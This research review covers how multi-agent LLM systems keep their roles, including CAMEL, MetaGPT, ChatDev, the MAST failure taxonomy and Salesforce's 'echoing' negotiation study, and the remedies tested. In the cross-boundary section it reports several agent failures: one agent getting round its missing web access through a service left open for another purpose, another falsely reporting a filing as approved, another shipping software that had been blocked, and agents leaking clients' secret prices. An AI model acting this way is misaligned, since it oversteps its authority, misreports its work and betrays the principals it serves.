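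In experiments on debate, where agents criticise each other's answers over several rounds, extra rounds sometimes improved the answers and sometimes made them worse. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), one round raised accuracy on a set of complex optimisation problems from 54.1% to 79.3%. Further rounds added little on most sets, though accuracy on a set of industrial problems kept improving up to the third round. On some simpler problems, more debate lowered accuracy. *L-MAD* (2026) tested limits of one to five rounds and found that legal answers gradually got worse with more discussion. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two agents did best with a single exchange of feedback, and in longer debates one agent often got stuck in "dead loops".

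These experiments varied the cap and measured cost, accuracy, deals or changes of position, but none measured whether agents kept their roles or voices. A researcher could fill much of this gap without new conversations, by cutting existing transcripts at different lengths and counting the flips avoided and the tasks left unfinished. Going by the published CAMEL figures, a six-message cap would have avoided nearly all the flips that Das and colleagues counted, but it would probably also have cut off most of the conversations before the work was done, since they averaged 14.4 messages.

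A turn limit is likely to help less with voice, because two agents can adopt each other's phrasing within a few messages. Some pairs of models fall into outright repetition within 25 turns.

### Fixed caps and natural endings

Easy tasks need fewer turns than hard ones, so several designers have tried to detect when a conversation is over instead of relying on a fixed cap. In CAMEL, one of the agents makes that decision and signals it with a code word. *Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024) had each agent reread the conversation after every message and judge whether it had finished. The agents were unreliable at this, so the researchers gave each one a random budget of messages and told it to say goodbye when the budget ran out.

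A program outside the conversation can decide when to end it instead, as SPASM's termination detector does. The check can be very simple. In *MARG* (2024), where a group of agents reviews scientific papers, a leader agent would thank the others, they would say it was welcome, and the leader would thank them again. These loops usually ended in identical messages, so the program looked for exact duplicates and told the agent not to send the message again.

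*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes a more elaborate stopping rule. After each round, a model judge scores how closely the agents' positions agree, from 0 to 1. A statistical test adds up the evidence from successive rounds and ends the debate once the total crosses a threshold. The designer sets this threshold by choosing acceptable error rates for stopping wrongly and continuing wrongly. The statistical guarantees hold only if the scores meet the test's assumptions.

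Agreement is a risky sign of success when agents are supposed to have opposing interests. A buyer agent that has started speaking for the hotel will agree with it very quickly, and a consensus detector would count that failure as a successful ending. For negotiations, it would be safer to check that a deal was completed and that its terms match the client's instructions.

Detectors are also worth using only if their benefits justify the extra computation. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) compared a short fixed limit with two rules that stopped a debate based on the agents' answers. The short limit used the fewest tokens and had the best average accuracy, though the other rules did better on some individual tasks. In debates that ran to 14 rounds, accuracy was already near its peak in rounds two to five.

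CAMEL still combines prompt rules with stopping rules and a turn limit. The project's current documentation, *Societies*, advertises "zero-role-flip" collaboration and lists the old bans among its built-in prompt rules. Its example program stops at the code word, when either agent terminates, or after 50 turns. Each turn is one message from each agent, so a conversation can run to 100 messages, two and a half times the original cap. The example loop doesn't separately check whether the assistant has started giving instructions, although that was the most common reason for ending an AI Society conversation in 2023.

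## MetaGPT and ChatDev: written procedures, structured documents and the audits that followed

CAMEL's agents could write almost anything as long as it came after the right label. Two other systems from the summer of 2023 gave agents much less freedom, because their designers decided beforehand which agent would do each step and what it had to hand over. Both systems imitate a software company and turn a short request into a program. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge et al., 2023) replaced conversation with documents, while *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu et al., 2023) kept conversation but split it into short chats between two agents.

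### MetaGPT's documents

A standard operating procedure is a company's written description of who takes each step of a job, in what order, and what they must produce. Hong and colleagues wrote such a procedure into their agents' prompts. Each agent gets a name, a job, a goal and some constraints. The agents also have different tools; for example, the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code.

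The paper's worked example begins with a user asking for a program to draw images with. The documents printed after this request describe something else, a colour meter that shows the red, green and blue values of the colour under the mouse, so the researchers may have combined two runs. The documents still show how work moves through the company:

- The product manager writes a requirements document with goals, user stories, a review of five competing products and a pool of requirements.
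- The architect turns this into a system design, which names the software libraries, lists the files and defines how the parts of the program call each other.
- The project manager breaks the design into tasks, one for each file.
- The engineer writes the files, runs them against tests and fixes errors, with at most three retries.
- The quality assurance (QA) engineer writes further tests and reviews the code.

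The agents publish these documents in a shared pool instead of sending them to each other, and each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its job requires. The architect, for example, reads the product manager's requirements but has little use for the QA engineer's reports. An agent starts work only when every document it depends on has arrived.

Hong and colleagues wanted to keep information from being distorted as it passed between agents and to cut idle chatter, such as a product manager and an architect asking each other about lunch. The design should also help agents keep their roles, because an agent that never gets a reply can't be thanked, flattered or ordered about by a partner. The architect also fills in a form with fields for files and interfaces, which leaves no place for a sales pitch. The later echoing study tried a much lighter structure, a single line in each message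 stating the agent's role.

A form controls the kind of content an agent produces, but it can't ensure that the content is correct. The architect's form has a field for anything unclear, and in the example the architect wrote that the requirement was clear. The one code file printed in the paper opens a window for choosing a colour and stores the choice. The printed tests check that the colour starts as black and that the program can read back a colour it has set. Neither the code nor the tests read a colour from the screen, which was the purpose of the meter. Other files may have done that, but a check that only confirmed each agent had filled in its form would have passed these documents either way.

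MetaGPT's forms leave little room for voice. Every product manager writes under the same headings, and an architect could show a distinctive manner only in a few sentences of explanation. This doesn't matter in a software company, but a tutoring simulation would fail without distinct voices.

### ChatDev's short chats

ChatDev divides the work into three phases (design, coding and testing) and splits these into five subtasks. In each subtask, an instructor agent says what to do and an assistant agent proposes solutions until the two agree. Qian and colleagues adopted CAMEL's prompts for both agents because they expected agents that simply exchanged messages to flip roles, repeat instructions and give empty replies.

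If a user asked ChatDev for the same colour meter, the chief executive agent would first talk with another officer, such as the chief product officer, and decide what kind of program to build. A programmer agent would write the code and then fill in any unfinished parts. A reviewer agent would read the code without running it, and might notice that the code never imports the library for reading the screen. A tester agent would then run the program and pass any error messages to the programmer. Each of these chats ends when two successive edits leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds.

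Within a phase, the agents see everything they have said to each other, but the next phase receives only the agreed solutions. If the chief product officer started talking like the chief executive during the design chat, the programmer would not see those messages. It would see only the resulting decision and could not tell that the wrong agent had made it.

ChatDev also lets its agents swap parts for a moment. Vague instructions often led the assistant to write incomplete or broken code, so Qian and colleagues had it ask for details before answering. They call this "communicative dehallucination", and describe it as a deliberate role reversal:

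ordinary exchange: instructor instructs → assistant answers

questions first: instructor instructs → (assistant asks → instructor explains), repeated as needed → assistant answers

In the colour meter's code review, the reviewer might say that the program can't read the screen. The programmer would ask for the exact names of the library and class to use, and would change the code only after the reviewer supplied them.

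The reversal changes who asks and who answers, but the reviewer still decides what needs fixing and the programmer still fixes it. A program that looks for role flips could easily mistake this reversal for one. CAMEL ended a conversation as soon as the assistant gave an instruction, and a request like "Tell me which class to import" looks much like an instruction. A designer who wants an agent to ask questions should therefore write that permission into its role, and a flip detector should allow for such questions.

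### What happened without the roles

Both teams ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much worse it performs. Hong and colleagues started with an engineer alone and added the other agents. They rated how well the programs ran, from 1 for failure to 4 for flawless. They also counted the corrections a person had to make, each up to three lines of code.

| Agents in MetaGPT | How well it runs (1–4) | Manual corrections | Cost |
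|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

The full team did far better than the engineer alone and cost about 50% more. But the scores are averages over only two tasks, so a 2.5 could mean one program rated 2 and another rated 3. Each added agent also meant another document and another call to the model, so a single agent told to write a requirements document, a design and a task list before coding might have done as well. Hong and colleagues did not test this.

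Qian and colleagues kept all the agents but deleted the role descriptions from their prompts, which comes closer to isolating the effect of a role. They scored completeness (the share of programs with no placeholder code), executability (the share that compiled and ran) and consistency (the similarity between embeddings of the request and the code). They multiplied the three to get a quality score.

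| Version of ChatDev | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.802 | 0.395 |
| Without the questions-first step | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.798 | 0.309 |
| Without roles | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.739 | 0.221 |

Removing the roles lowered quality more than any other change tested, by 44%, compared with 22% when the assistant stopped asking questions first. The three scores in the bottom row multiply to 0.231 rather than the reported quality score, but this small discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking. Nearly all the damage was to executability, as about three in ten programs stopped working.

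The explanation seems to lie in the useful instructions that the role descriptions contained. The programmer's description included an instruction to prefer graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote plain command-line programs. The reviewer's included an instruction to look carefully for bugs, and without it the reviewer gave vague feedback that led to few changes. The missing reviewer instruction is the more likely cause of the broken programs, since a command-line program should be easier to get running than a graphical one.

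So the ablations measured software quality, not whether agents kept to their roles. An agent without an assigned role can't depart from one, and a program may still run even if the programmer took over the reviewer's job. A test of role-keeping would keep the role descriptions, vary the procedure around them, and count the messages in which an agent did another agent's work. Maliha and colleagues later used a fixed workflow as a baseline when they measured role consistency.

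It also isn't clear whether documents work better than short chats, because each team found that its own system did better. On seven tasks, Hong and colleagues rated how well the programs ran, giving MetaGPT's 3.75 out of 4 and ChatDev's 2.25. Qian and colleagues found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's, and human judges preferred ChatDev's program in 88% of comparisons. The two teams used different tasks, scoring and models. Qian and colleagues ran everything on ChatGPT-3.5, while MetaGPT's best results came with GPT-4. On five tasks, moving MetaGPT from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 lowered its rating from 3.8 to 2.8. Long documents may simply have been too difficult for ChatGPT-3.5, in which case today's models would have little trouble with them.

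### The MAST audit

Neither team published a count of how often its agents left their roles. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which studied traces from seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. A trace is the full record of what agents wrote and did during a run. Human experts read a sample and sorted the problems into 14 types of failure, named the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). A model judge then applied these labels to more than 1,600 traces, sometimes giving one trace several labels.

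The label "disobey role specification" applies when an agent fails to keep to the responsibilities and limits of its assigned role, which may lead it to behave like another agent. In the example, from ChatDev's design phase, the chief product officer was supposed to work out the product's requirements with the chief executive. Instead, it sometimes defined the product vision by itself and made the final decisions, which was the chief executive's job.

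This definition covers role but not voice, so a chief product officer agent that only adopted the chief executive's phrasing would not get the label.

In the study's latest revision (October 2025), this label makes up 1.5% of all failure labels. Repeated steps account for 15.7%, and mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions for 13.2%. Readers may come across other figures because the percentages changed between revisions and one diagram in the latest revision still shows old ones. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an earlier set, with 41.77% of failures in specification, 36.94% in misalignment between agents and 21.30% in verification. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks on agents' work, leaves out the shares of individual failures because of these inconsistencies.

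In that earlier set, disobeying the role made up 0.5% of the labels. The old percentages all fit a total of 601 labels, so 0.5% would be just three. The rise to 1.5% therefore doesn't suggest that agents became worse at keeping their roles, because the researchers had started from a handful of cases and then labelled many more traces.

### Repairing the roles and the layout

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems. In ChatDev, they had seen the chief product officer end discussions with the chief executive before the two had dealt with all the constraints. They rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the code-checking agents to look for unusual cases specific to the task.

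ChatDev normally passes work down a one-way chain. In a separate trial, the work instead went round a loop until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the code had satisfied every review, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds.

The original ChatDev solved 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). The new role descriptions raised this to 11 (34.4%) and the new layout to 13 (40.6%). Even if both repaired versions still solved the original eight, three changed results would all be gains or all be losses by chance one time in four, and five changed results one time in sixteen. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that ChatDev already solved about 90% of the time, neither repair gained as much as two percentage points.

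The other system solved mathematics problems. A clearer prompt with a section on verification raised its accuracy from about 85% to about 90%. Giving the work to three agents with distinct roles (a solver, a coder and a verifier) helped about as much when the agents ran on GPT-4o, but barely at all on GPT-4.

These repairs are poor evidence that better role descriptions keep agents in their roles. The new ChatDev prompts changed both the agents' authority and their testing instructions, so either change could have produced the three extra programs. The researchers also counted failures of each type before and after the repairs, and the counts for disobeying the role barely changed, like those for most other types. Because this failure is so uncommon, 32 tasks could hardly have shown an improvement anyway.

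### Why the label is so uncommon

Agents in these seven frameworks may in fact have left their roles only rarely. They all worked for the same user, so no agent had a partner whose interests could win it over, as the hotel's interests won over the invented buyer. ChatDev's chats were also short, and MetaGPT had no chat in which an agent could leave its role. Most of the role flips that Das and colleagues found in CAMEL came after the sixth message, which a short chat might never reach.

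The 1.5% figure understates how common the failure was, though, because it is a share of labels, not runs. The older set had about 600 labels for a little over 200 tasks, or roughly three per task. If the larger set has a similar ratio, about 4.5% of its traces contain a disobeyed role. That is no lower than the 2.94% of CAMEL conversations with a flip, although the two studies defined the failure differently.

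The judge may also have missed cases. To see that the chief product officer has overstepped, a reader has to know the limits of that job and notice that a sensible decision came from the wrong agent. Cemri and colleagues found good agreement between their judge and human experts, with a kappa of 0.77, but they measured it across all 14 labels, so it is very weak evidence of accuracy on a rare one. A judge that missed every disobeyed role and got everything else right would still find 98.5% of the failures.

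*MASIF* (2026) gives an idea of how much a judge can miss. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro to search 1,828 traces step by step, 1,048 of them from the MAST collection, for what it calls implicit failures. Two people then checked 45 of the traces and found 21 failures that the judge had missed, spread over 11 traces. Only five of the 21 were found by both people, so each missed much of what the other saw, and there were probably more that nobody found. The failures were of many kinds, and disobeyed roles could be easier or harder to spot than average.

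*EAIR* (2026) re-examined 100 MAST traces without assuming the original labels were correct, since a model had produced them. Its auditor, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had to cite a specific step and an exact quotation for every finding, and it reported problems in 29 traces. Requiring a quotation protects against invented failures, but it may work badly for detecting when one agent takes over another's role. This can happen gradually, through a series of reasonable suggestions, with no single sentence that proves it.

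The judge probably gave some of the cases other labels. If a verifier starts planning and never runs its tests, the judge could label the trace "no or incomplete verification", which makes up 8.2% of the labels. In their own repair, Cemri and colleagues treated the chief product officer's habit of ending discussions early as a role problem, yet MAST has a separate label for premature termination, at 6.2%. The judge could apply both labels, but the missing test or the abrupt ending is much easier to see than the overstepped role behind it. *MASIF* found a similar difficulty when four models judged the same 90 traces and differed mainly over how finely to divide the failures and where one ended and the next began.

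The overlap between labels seems the most important of these explanations, because it would hide disobeyed roles even from a careful judge. A researcher could check this without new experiments by giving a judge the role descriptions from a few hundred MAST traces, having it decide which role's job each message falls under, and comparing its answers with the existing labels.

### Agents with different principals

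Unlike the agents in a software team, the buyer and hotel agents each have their own principal and their own secrets. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026), Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues studied agents of this kind in more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer service, security incidents, markets and contract negotiations. Shekkizhar had also led the echoing study. Each agent ran in a separate container with private files and tools, and could reach the others only by message. The agents used recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

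For every run, the researchers recorded what each agent had done on its machine, checked whether the final product was correct, and had a judge assess how each agent had behaved towards its own principal. From this they drew up A²-Failures, a taxonomy of 20 types of failure in four groups: finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct.

They also matched their failures to the closest ones in MAST, pairing MAST's failure of disobeying the role with an agent that can't reach its goal by legitimate means and looks for a way around its restrictions. In one scenario, an agent without web access got an answer through a service that its designers had left open for another purpose, and its team received full marks. The agent had exceeded the authority of its role without adopting anyone else's identity.

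Several other failures of conduct involve an agent's duties to its principal. In a lease negotiation, the seller's agent had orders to keep its lowest acceptable price of $350,000 secret. After agreeing terms, it sent the buyer's agent a full copy of its filing, including the price. The final contract still passed every check. In another case, a specialist on a negotiating team reported a document as "Approved and filed", but the team's lead agent found no record of the approval.

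Whether such conduct breaks a role depends on whom the agent represents. MAST counts withholding information as a failure, which makes sense for a team with a common goal, but a negotiator that withholds its client's price limit is doing its job. To assess such agents, a judge therefore needs to see their private instructions as well as their messages.

An agent could also keep to its role and still achieve nothing. In one scenario, a security agent had to decide whether a software release was safe, and a release agent had private orders to ship it. The security agent asked for a list of the software's components, but the release agent refused. The security agent then filed a decision to block the release, as its role required, but the release agent shipped the software anyway. The run still scored 0.88 out of 1.

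A security investigation went wrong in a way that looks more like echoing. An analyst agent had evidence that one machine was compromised, but the lead agent had isolated a different one and refused to change the target when the analyst pointed out the conflict. The analyst's final report named the right machine in the text but listed the one the lead had isolated in the field for the isolated computer. Shekkizhar and colleagues present this as a failure to act on a contradiction, though the entry could also be read as an accurate record of what the lead had done. Either way, a program that read only the structured field would have missed the analyst's disagreement.

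None of the 20 failures is echoing. The newer agents may rarely have taken on a partner's identity, or the researchers, who relied mostly on automated tagging, may have filed such cases under other labels. There is some reason to suspect the second explanation, because they report that agents which noticed a contradiction often put the other side's satisfaction ahead of their own principal's orders. The invented buyer that ended up selling rooms would fit that description well. The study lists which failures occurred but not how often, so we can't tell from it whether echoing has become rarer.

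Across 180 runs of these negotiations, teams that divided one side's work among four agents scored lower than teams of two, whichever model played the buyer. But in MetaGPT's ablation, the largest team got the best result. Each agent added to that team supplied a document that the next one needed, whereas the negotiating agents had more colleagues to consult and more chances to misreport what they had done.

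The agents did sometimes respect role boundaries that no program enforced. In a data-release scenario, an engineer agent needed a sign-off from a governance agent. It could have written the sign-off file itself but declined, telling the governance agent that "a sign-off is your instrument, not mine".

A designer can't count on one agent to obey another's decision. In the blocked software release, the security agent's decision was only a message, and nothing in the system made the release agent follow it. Agents in the study never checked another agent's factual claim against a source on their own initiative. The checks that worked were built into the procedure, such as a comparison of two files that had to match before a release could go ahead.

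MetaGPT has a simple version of this, since an agent can't start until it has the documents it needs. For the software release, the equivalent would be a program that blocks shipping until the security agent approves. *Maat* proposes such fixed checks at each handover, including one for whether an agent has stayed within its declared role, though that check has had little public testing.

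## The Salesforce negotiation study: stronger prompts, more reasoning and a role field in each message

A program can block a software release until the right agent approves it, but it can't as easily stop a buyer agent from talking like a seller, because negotiating is mostly exchanging messages. Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research tried four remedies in the study that named echoing: stronger role prompts, longer reasoning, reminders, and a separate field in every message where each agent had to state its role.

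### Private goals and private tools

In three settings, a customer agent bargained with a seller agent over hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. In a fourth, a patient agent consulted a doctor agent, with no payment involved. Each agent had private instructions, tools and a scoring rule. For example, the hotel agent could look up and book rooms, while the customer agent could save and compare offers. A turn was one agent's message plus any tool use before it. A conversation ended when the agents finished the task or had each taken about 12 turns.

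The two sides' scores conflicted, but a deal could still help both. In the hotel prompts printed with the study, the customer loses a point for each extra dollar and gains three for breakfast. The hotel gains a tenth of a point for each dollar of profit and one point for each extra it sells. Adding breakfast for $2 would raise both scores, even if the breakfast cost the hotel $10 to serve.

The researchers ran customers on 20 versions of seven models, counting different reasoning settings as separate versions, but sellers on only three models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). That makes 60 pairings for the three trades. Two more customer versions and the medical setting bring the study to 66 pairings and more than 2,500 conversations, with at least ten runs per configuration.

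The researchers ran about 2,000 conversations across 60 pairings and three trades, or about 11 per pairing in each trade. If they divided those evenly among three levels of role prompt, each combination had about four. The averages over many pairings are therefore much more reliable than the result for any single combination.

### How often the agents echoed

In one hotel conversation, the customer agent accepted a room at $140 and gave its name as John Smith. The hotel agent confirmed the booking. The customer agent then replied, "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" It repeated the details of the reservation and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

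Across customer models, between 5% and 70% of conversations contained echoing. The four models with the clearest published figures differed in how much the trade mattered and in when echoing began:

| Customer's model | Echoing across the three trades | Average turn of first echo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | about 3 to 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | about 3 to 4 |

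GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply negotiations. The echoing rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also varied by about 43 percentage points between industries. Testing a customer agent only on supply contracts could therefore badly mislead a designer about how it would behave when buying a car.

Agents echoed much less in the medical consultations. Llama 3.1 8B echoed in 30% of them, the Gemini 2.5 models in 15% to 18% and GPT-5 in 2%, and the other models didn't echo at all. In one failure, a patient agent interpreted its own blood-sugar readings, telling the doctor agent that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like", and the doctor agent thanked it for the details.

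Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that a doctor's clear authority helps both agents stay in their roles. The medical setting also had no sale to close, which might matter just as much. Across all models, echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns. The typical slip therefore came about two turns before the end, when a seller is confirming terms and thanking the customer, and the customer has those phrases in its recent context.

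The researchers take the late onset of echoing as a hint that the agents' attention to their roles fades, but the closing phrases could also explain it. The existing transcripts could help decide between the two explanations. Echoing should begin at a similar turn whether the agents agree quickly or slowly if fading attention is responsible, but after they agree, whenever that happens, if the closing phrases are. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 fit neither explanation well, but they echoed so rarely that their averages are based on few cases.

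A late echo can also be harmless. Mr. Smith's agent began to talk like the hotel only after it had secured a room $10 under the printed budget, with breakfast and late checkout included. In the supply trade, by contrast, the customer agent took over the seller's role during the negotiation. When the seller agent said that it had no details of a certain battery in its catalogue, the customer agent formally offered to supply 100,000 of them for $320,000.

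### Why the customers slipped more

The judge attributed most of the echoing in all three trades to the customers. Shekkizhar and colleagues explain this by the models' training as helpful assistants. In *The A2A Semantic Layer*, Salesforce's plain-language account of the problem, Adam Earle, one of the researchers, adds that two models trained to be accommodating fall into a loop of agreement. The activation study by Jeong and colleagues is consistent with this, since the direction they found for the user's side of a conversation points away from traits such as "accommodating" and "cooperative", though only modestly.

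But the study's design probably exaggerated the difference. The researchers chose seller models partly because those models echoed little, and none of the sellers ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge's printed instructions for hotel bookings list several signs of a customer talking like a hotel, but have no matching list for a hotel talking like a customer. A fairer comparison would run the same model on both sides and give the judge equally detailed signs for each.

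The customer's prompt may also have caused some of the trouble. It includes the line "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which describes a hotel employee. The hotel agent's prompt has almost the same line, with "upselling rooms" in place of "room assignments". Both prompts promise a commission, and the customer's scoring rule lists savings under the heading "Profit". The title "customer agent" is ambiguous too, since a model's training data probably contains far more about agents who serve customers than about agents who are customers.

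### Three levels of role prompt

The researchers kept all of those lines in the prompt while strengthening its opening. The weakest version only named the agent's job. The next also told it to act as someone who needed a room and wanted good value. The strongest, which they call the identity boundary, added that the agent represented only the customer and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue.

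Some models improved modestly with stronger prompts, but Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations across all versions of the prompt. OpenAI's models gave mixed results. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that prompting can reduce echoing but probably can't eliminate it, and they compare the problem to hallucination.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because even the strongest prompt didn't forbid the behaviour the judge looked for. It had no rule such as "Never confirm a booking" or "Never speak as the hotel". Its added sentences were about the agent's interests, while most of the judge's warning signs were about the agent's language. An agent could follow the prompt, bargain hard for its client, and still finish with "We look forward to welcoming you".

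CAMEL's ban on instructing the partner was more direct, but its agents still broke it. A useful test for the hotel customer would add a short list of forbidden acts and remove the lines that sound like hotel work. It would also specify whom the agent is booking for, since the room is "for yourself" in the strongest prompt but for a human client in the instructions beneath it.

### More reasoning

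Customer agents echoed in 32.8% of conversations when they ran on models that write out private reasoning before answering, compared with 37.7% on models without reasoning. Reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice that it is about to speak for the wrong side. Developers can often set how much a model reasons, but the setting made almost no difference to the rate, which was 32.7% at low effort, 32.8% at medium and 32.9% at high.

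Reasoning may not have caused the 4.9-point gap. If a quarter of the roughly 2,000 conversations had customers without reasoning, the gap would have a margin of error of about five points from sampling alone. The two groups also contained different models. Comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off avoid that problem, and they showed no meaningful reduction.

The printed reasoning suggests why more reasoning didn't help. One Gemini 2.5 Pro customer reasoned that "the user wants me to book a hotel room" and planned to report the details "back to the user", but only the hotel agent would read its message. The model seems to have confused its client with its negotiating partner, an easy mistake when the program labels the partner's messages "user".

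The reasoning behind the battery offer came from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest effort. It includes the phrase "As a customer agent", so the agent had named its role correctly but still wrote as the supplier. Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that such reasoning may only justify a decision the model has already made by other means, in which case longer reasoning would only add to the justification.

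### Reminders that leaked

The researchers also tried what they call identity refresh. Every few turns, the program added two lines to the end of the agent's own latest message in its history. The first was the heading "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction:", and the second repeated the agent's identity from the system prompt.

The agent's context now contained messages, labelled as its own, that ended with this heading, so it began to write the heading itself in messages its partner would see. One customer agent told the hotel agent, "I've saved your booking details", asked whether it could help with anything else, and ended with the heading and the words "You are a customer agent."

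This reminder probably made matters worse, for a reason the researchers don't mention. In the system prompt, "you" refers to the agent reading it, but in a message to the hotel agent, "You are a customer agent" assigns the customer's role to the hotel agent. The reminder also came too late, since the customer agent had already spoken as hotel staff earlier in the same message.

Shekkizhar and colleagues do not give an echoing rate for identity refresh. They report only that it disrupted the conversations and often increased the confusion. Their experiment is good evidence against writing reminders into an agent's past messages, but not against reminders in general, and the reminders that Leins and colleagues tested worked.

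### The role field

For the fourth remedy, the researchers required every message to fill two fields:

```
role      text   "Short description of the agent's identity or role"
message   text   "The complete response to input message"
```

A customer's reply might then look like this:

```
{
  "role": "customer agent booking a hotel room",
  "message": "Could you include breakfast at $150?"
}
```

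The program read the form, removed the role, and passed only the message to the other agent. Because a model writes its output in order, it would normally fill in the role, stating whom it represents, just before writing the message. Identity refresh had used much the same information, but the program wrote that statement itself, placed it after the message, and left it where the agent could copy it into the conversation.

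With the role field, echoing fell to about 9% in tests of 24 configurations, which used only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers left out both Gemini models, which at the time could not reliably combine tools with structured output. The paper's abstract also gives a range of 5% to 70% for echoing, but the 70% is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the role field did not cut echoing from 70% to 9%.

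GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had little room to improve, since they already echoed in only 2% to 13% of conversations, depending on the trade. GPT-4o echoed more often, with a simple average of 33% across the three trades. The researchers state that GPT and Sonnet variants fell below 10% with the role field. If that holds for GPT-4o alone, the field removed more than two-thirds of its echoing.

A rough baseline for the whole group can be worked out from the published averages. Twenty-four configurations would fit 12 GPT and Sonnet customers, each paired with the two sellers that didn't run on Gemini. Those 12 would be 60% of the 20 customer versions, which gives:

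overall rate = 0.6 × GPT and Sonnet rate + 0.4 × Gemini rate

The overall rate must lie between the 32.8% for reasoning models and the 37.7% for the rest, so 34% is a reasonable guess. If the Gemini customers averaged 50%, the GPT and Sonnet customers averaged (34 − 0.4 × 50) / 0.6 ≈ 23%. That figure would be 17% if the Gemini customers averaged 60%, and 30% if they averaged 40%.

On these figures, the role field cut echoing from between 17% and 30% to 9%, a reduction of roughly half to 70%. This estimate doesn't account for any effect of dropping the Gemini seller, and the judge may have wrongly flagged some of the remaining 9%. Even so, the field looks like the most effective of the four remedies, and it adds only a few words to each message.

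Maliha and colleagues later found a smaller benefit in teams of ten or twelve agents, where a role field raised the share of in-role messages by about five percentage points over prompts alone.

### Is it the role or the format?

Shekkizhar and colleagues credit the improvement to making the agent assert its identity. But the agents with a role field also wrote in a structured format, which could have had its own effect. A model may treat filling in fields as a technical task and be less likely to start sounding like a friendly assistant.

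The evidence on either side is thin. The o3 customer named its role in its reasoning and echoed anyway, so stating a role doesn't always prevent echoing, though one case can't show how often it does. In a later study of agents with different principals, Shekkizhar and a different group of colleagues found that replacing the standard message protocol with a simple relay made no consistent difference to outcomes. This suggests that how messages are packaged may have little effect by itself, but the study didn't count echoes, and a transport protocol affects how a message travels more than how an agent writes it.

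An experiment could separate the explanations by running the same customers and sellers in five versions:

| Version | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Plain | The message alone |
| Plain with role | A line stating its role, then the message |
| Form | A form with only a message field |
| Form with neutral field | Today's date, then the message |
| Form with role field | Its role, then the message |

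In the two versions with a role, the program would remove the role before passing the message on. If using a form is what reduces echoing, all three forms should reduce it. If stating the role is what reduces echoing, the plain version with a role line should do about as well as the form with a role field. The neutral field tests whether writing anything at all before the message helps.

A researcher would need about 160 conversations per version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 9% and 20% echoing, and about 630 to detect a difference between 9% and 14%. Testing five versions with 630 conversations each would take about 3,150 conversations, somewhat more than the original study used.

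It is unknown whether the role field got customers better deals, so the experiment should also record the price each customer paid. The human reviewers who checked the judge had instructions to look for abandoned roles and disregard the outcome of the negotiation. In Salesforce's example of echoing, a shopper's agent tries to return shoes and ends up urging the shop to charge a higher restocking fee. If the agent had quietly accepted the fee, it would have served its client almost as badly, but the judge might have passed it because it still sounded like a customer.

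### Formats that rule out the wrong move

The role field doesn't restrict the rest of the message, so a customer can correctly fill in "customer agent" and then write a hotel confirmation. A stricter format can make some oversteps impossible. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) studies teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer. In one version, the planner must fill in a form that has no field for a final answer, so it can't submit one. The reviewer can accept the executor's answer but has nowhere to write its own.

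A buyer's form could work similarly. The buyer would choose to ask, bid, accept or leave, and the program would check any price against the client's budget. The form would have no option to confirm a booking. Salesforce is planning something similar, with standard formats for offers, counteroffers and agreements. Such a form would keep the agent in the buyer's role better than a role field does, but it would leave little of the buyer's voice. It can also introduce new failures, as in *Beyond Division of Labor*, where a model that keeps producing invalid forms can use up all its permitted retries.

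### Models of 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the echoing experiment on models released in 2026. The newest model that played the customer was GPT-5, from August 2025, and it echoed least. But GPT-4.1, an older model without reasoning, did nearly as well, so GPT-5's result doesn't clearly show that the problem is fading.

The later study by Shekkizhar and other colleagues used newer models. It doesn't report a rate of echoing, but in some of its transcripts the customer agents firmly represent their own side. In a negotiation over cloud computing, the buyer's agent confirmed the terms line by line and redid the arithmetic instead of copying the seller's. But buyer agents in the study also routinely disclosed their clients' private spending policies to sellers.

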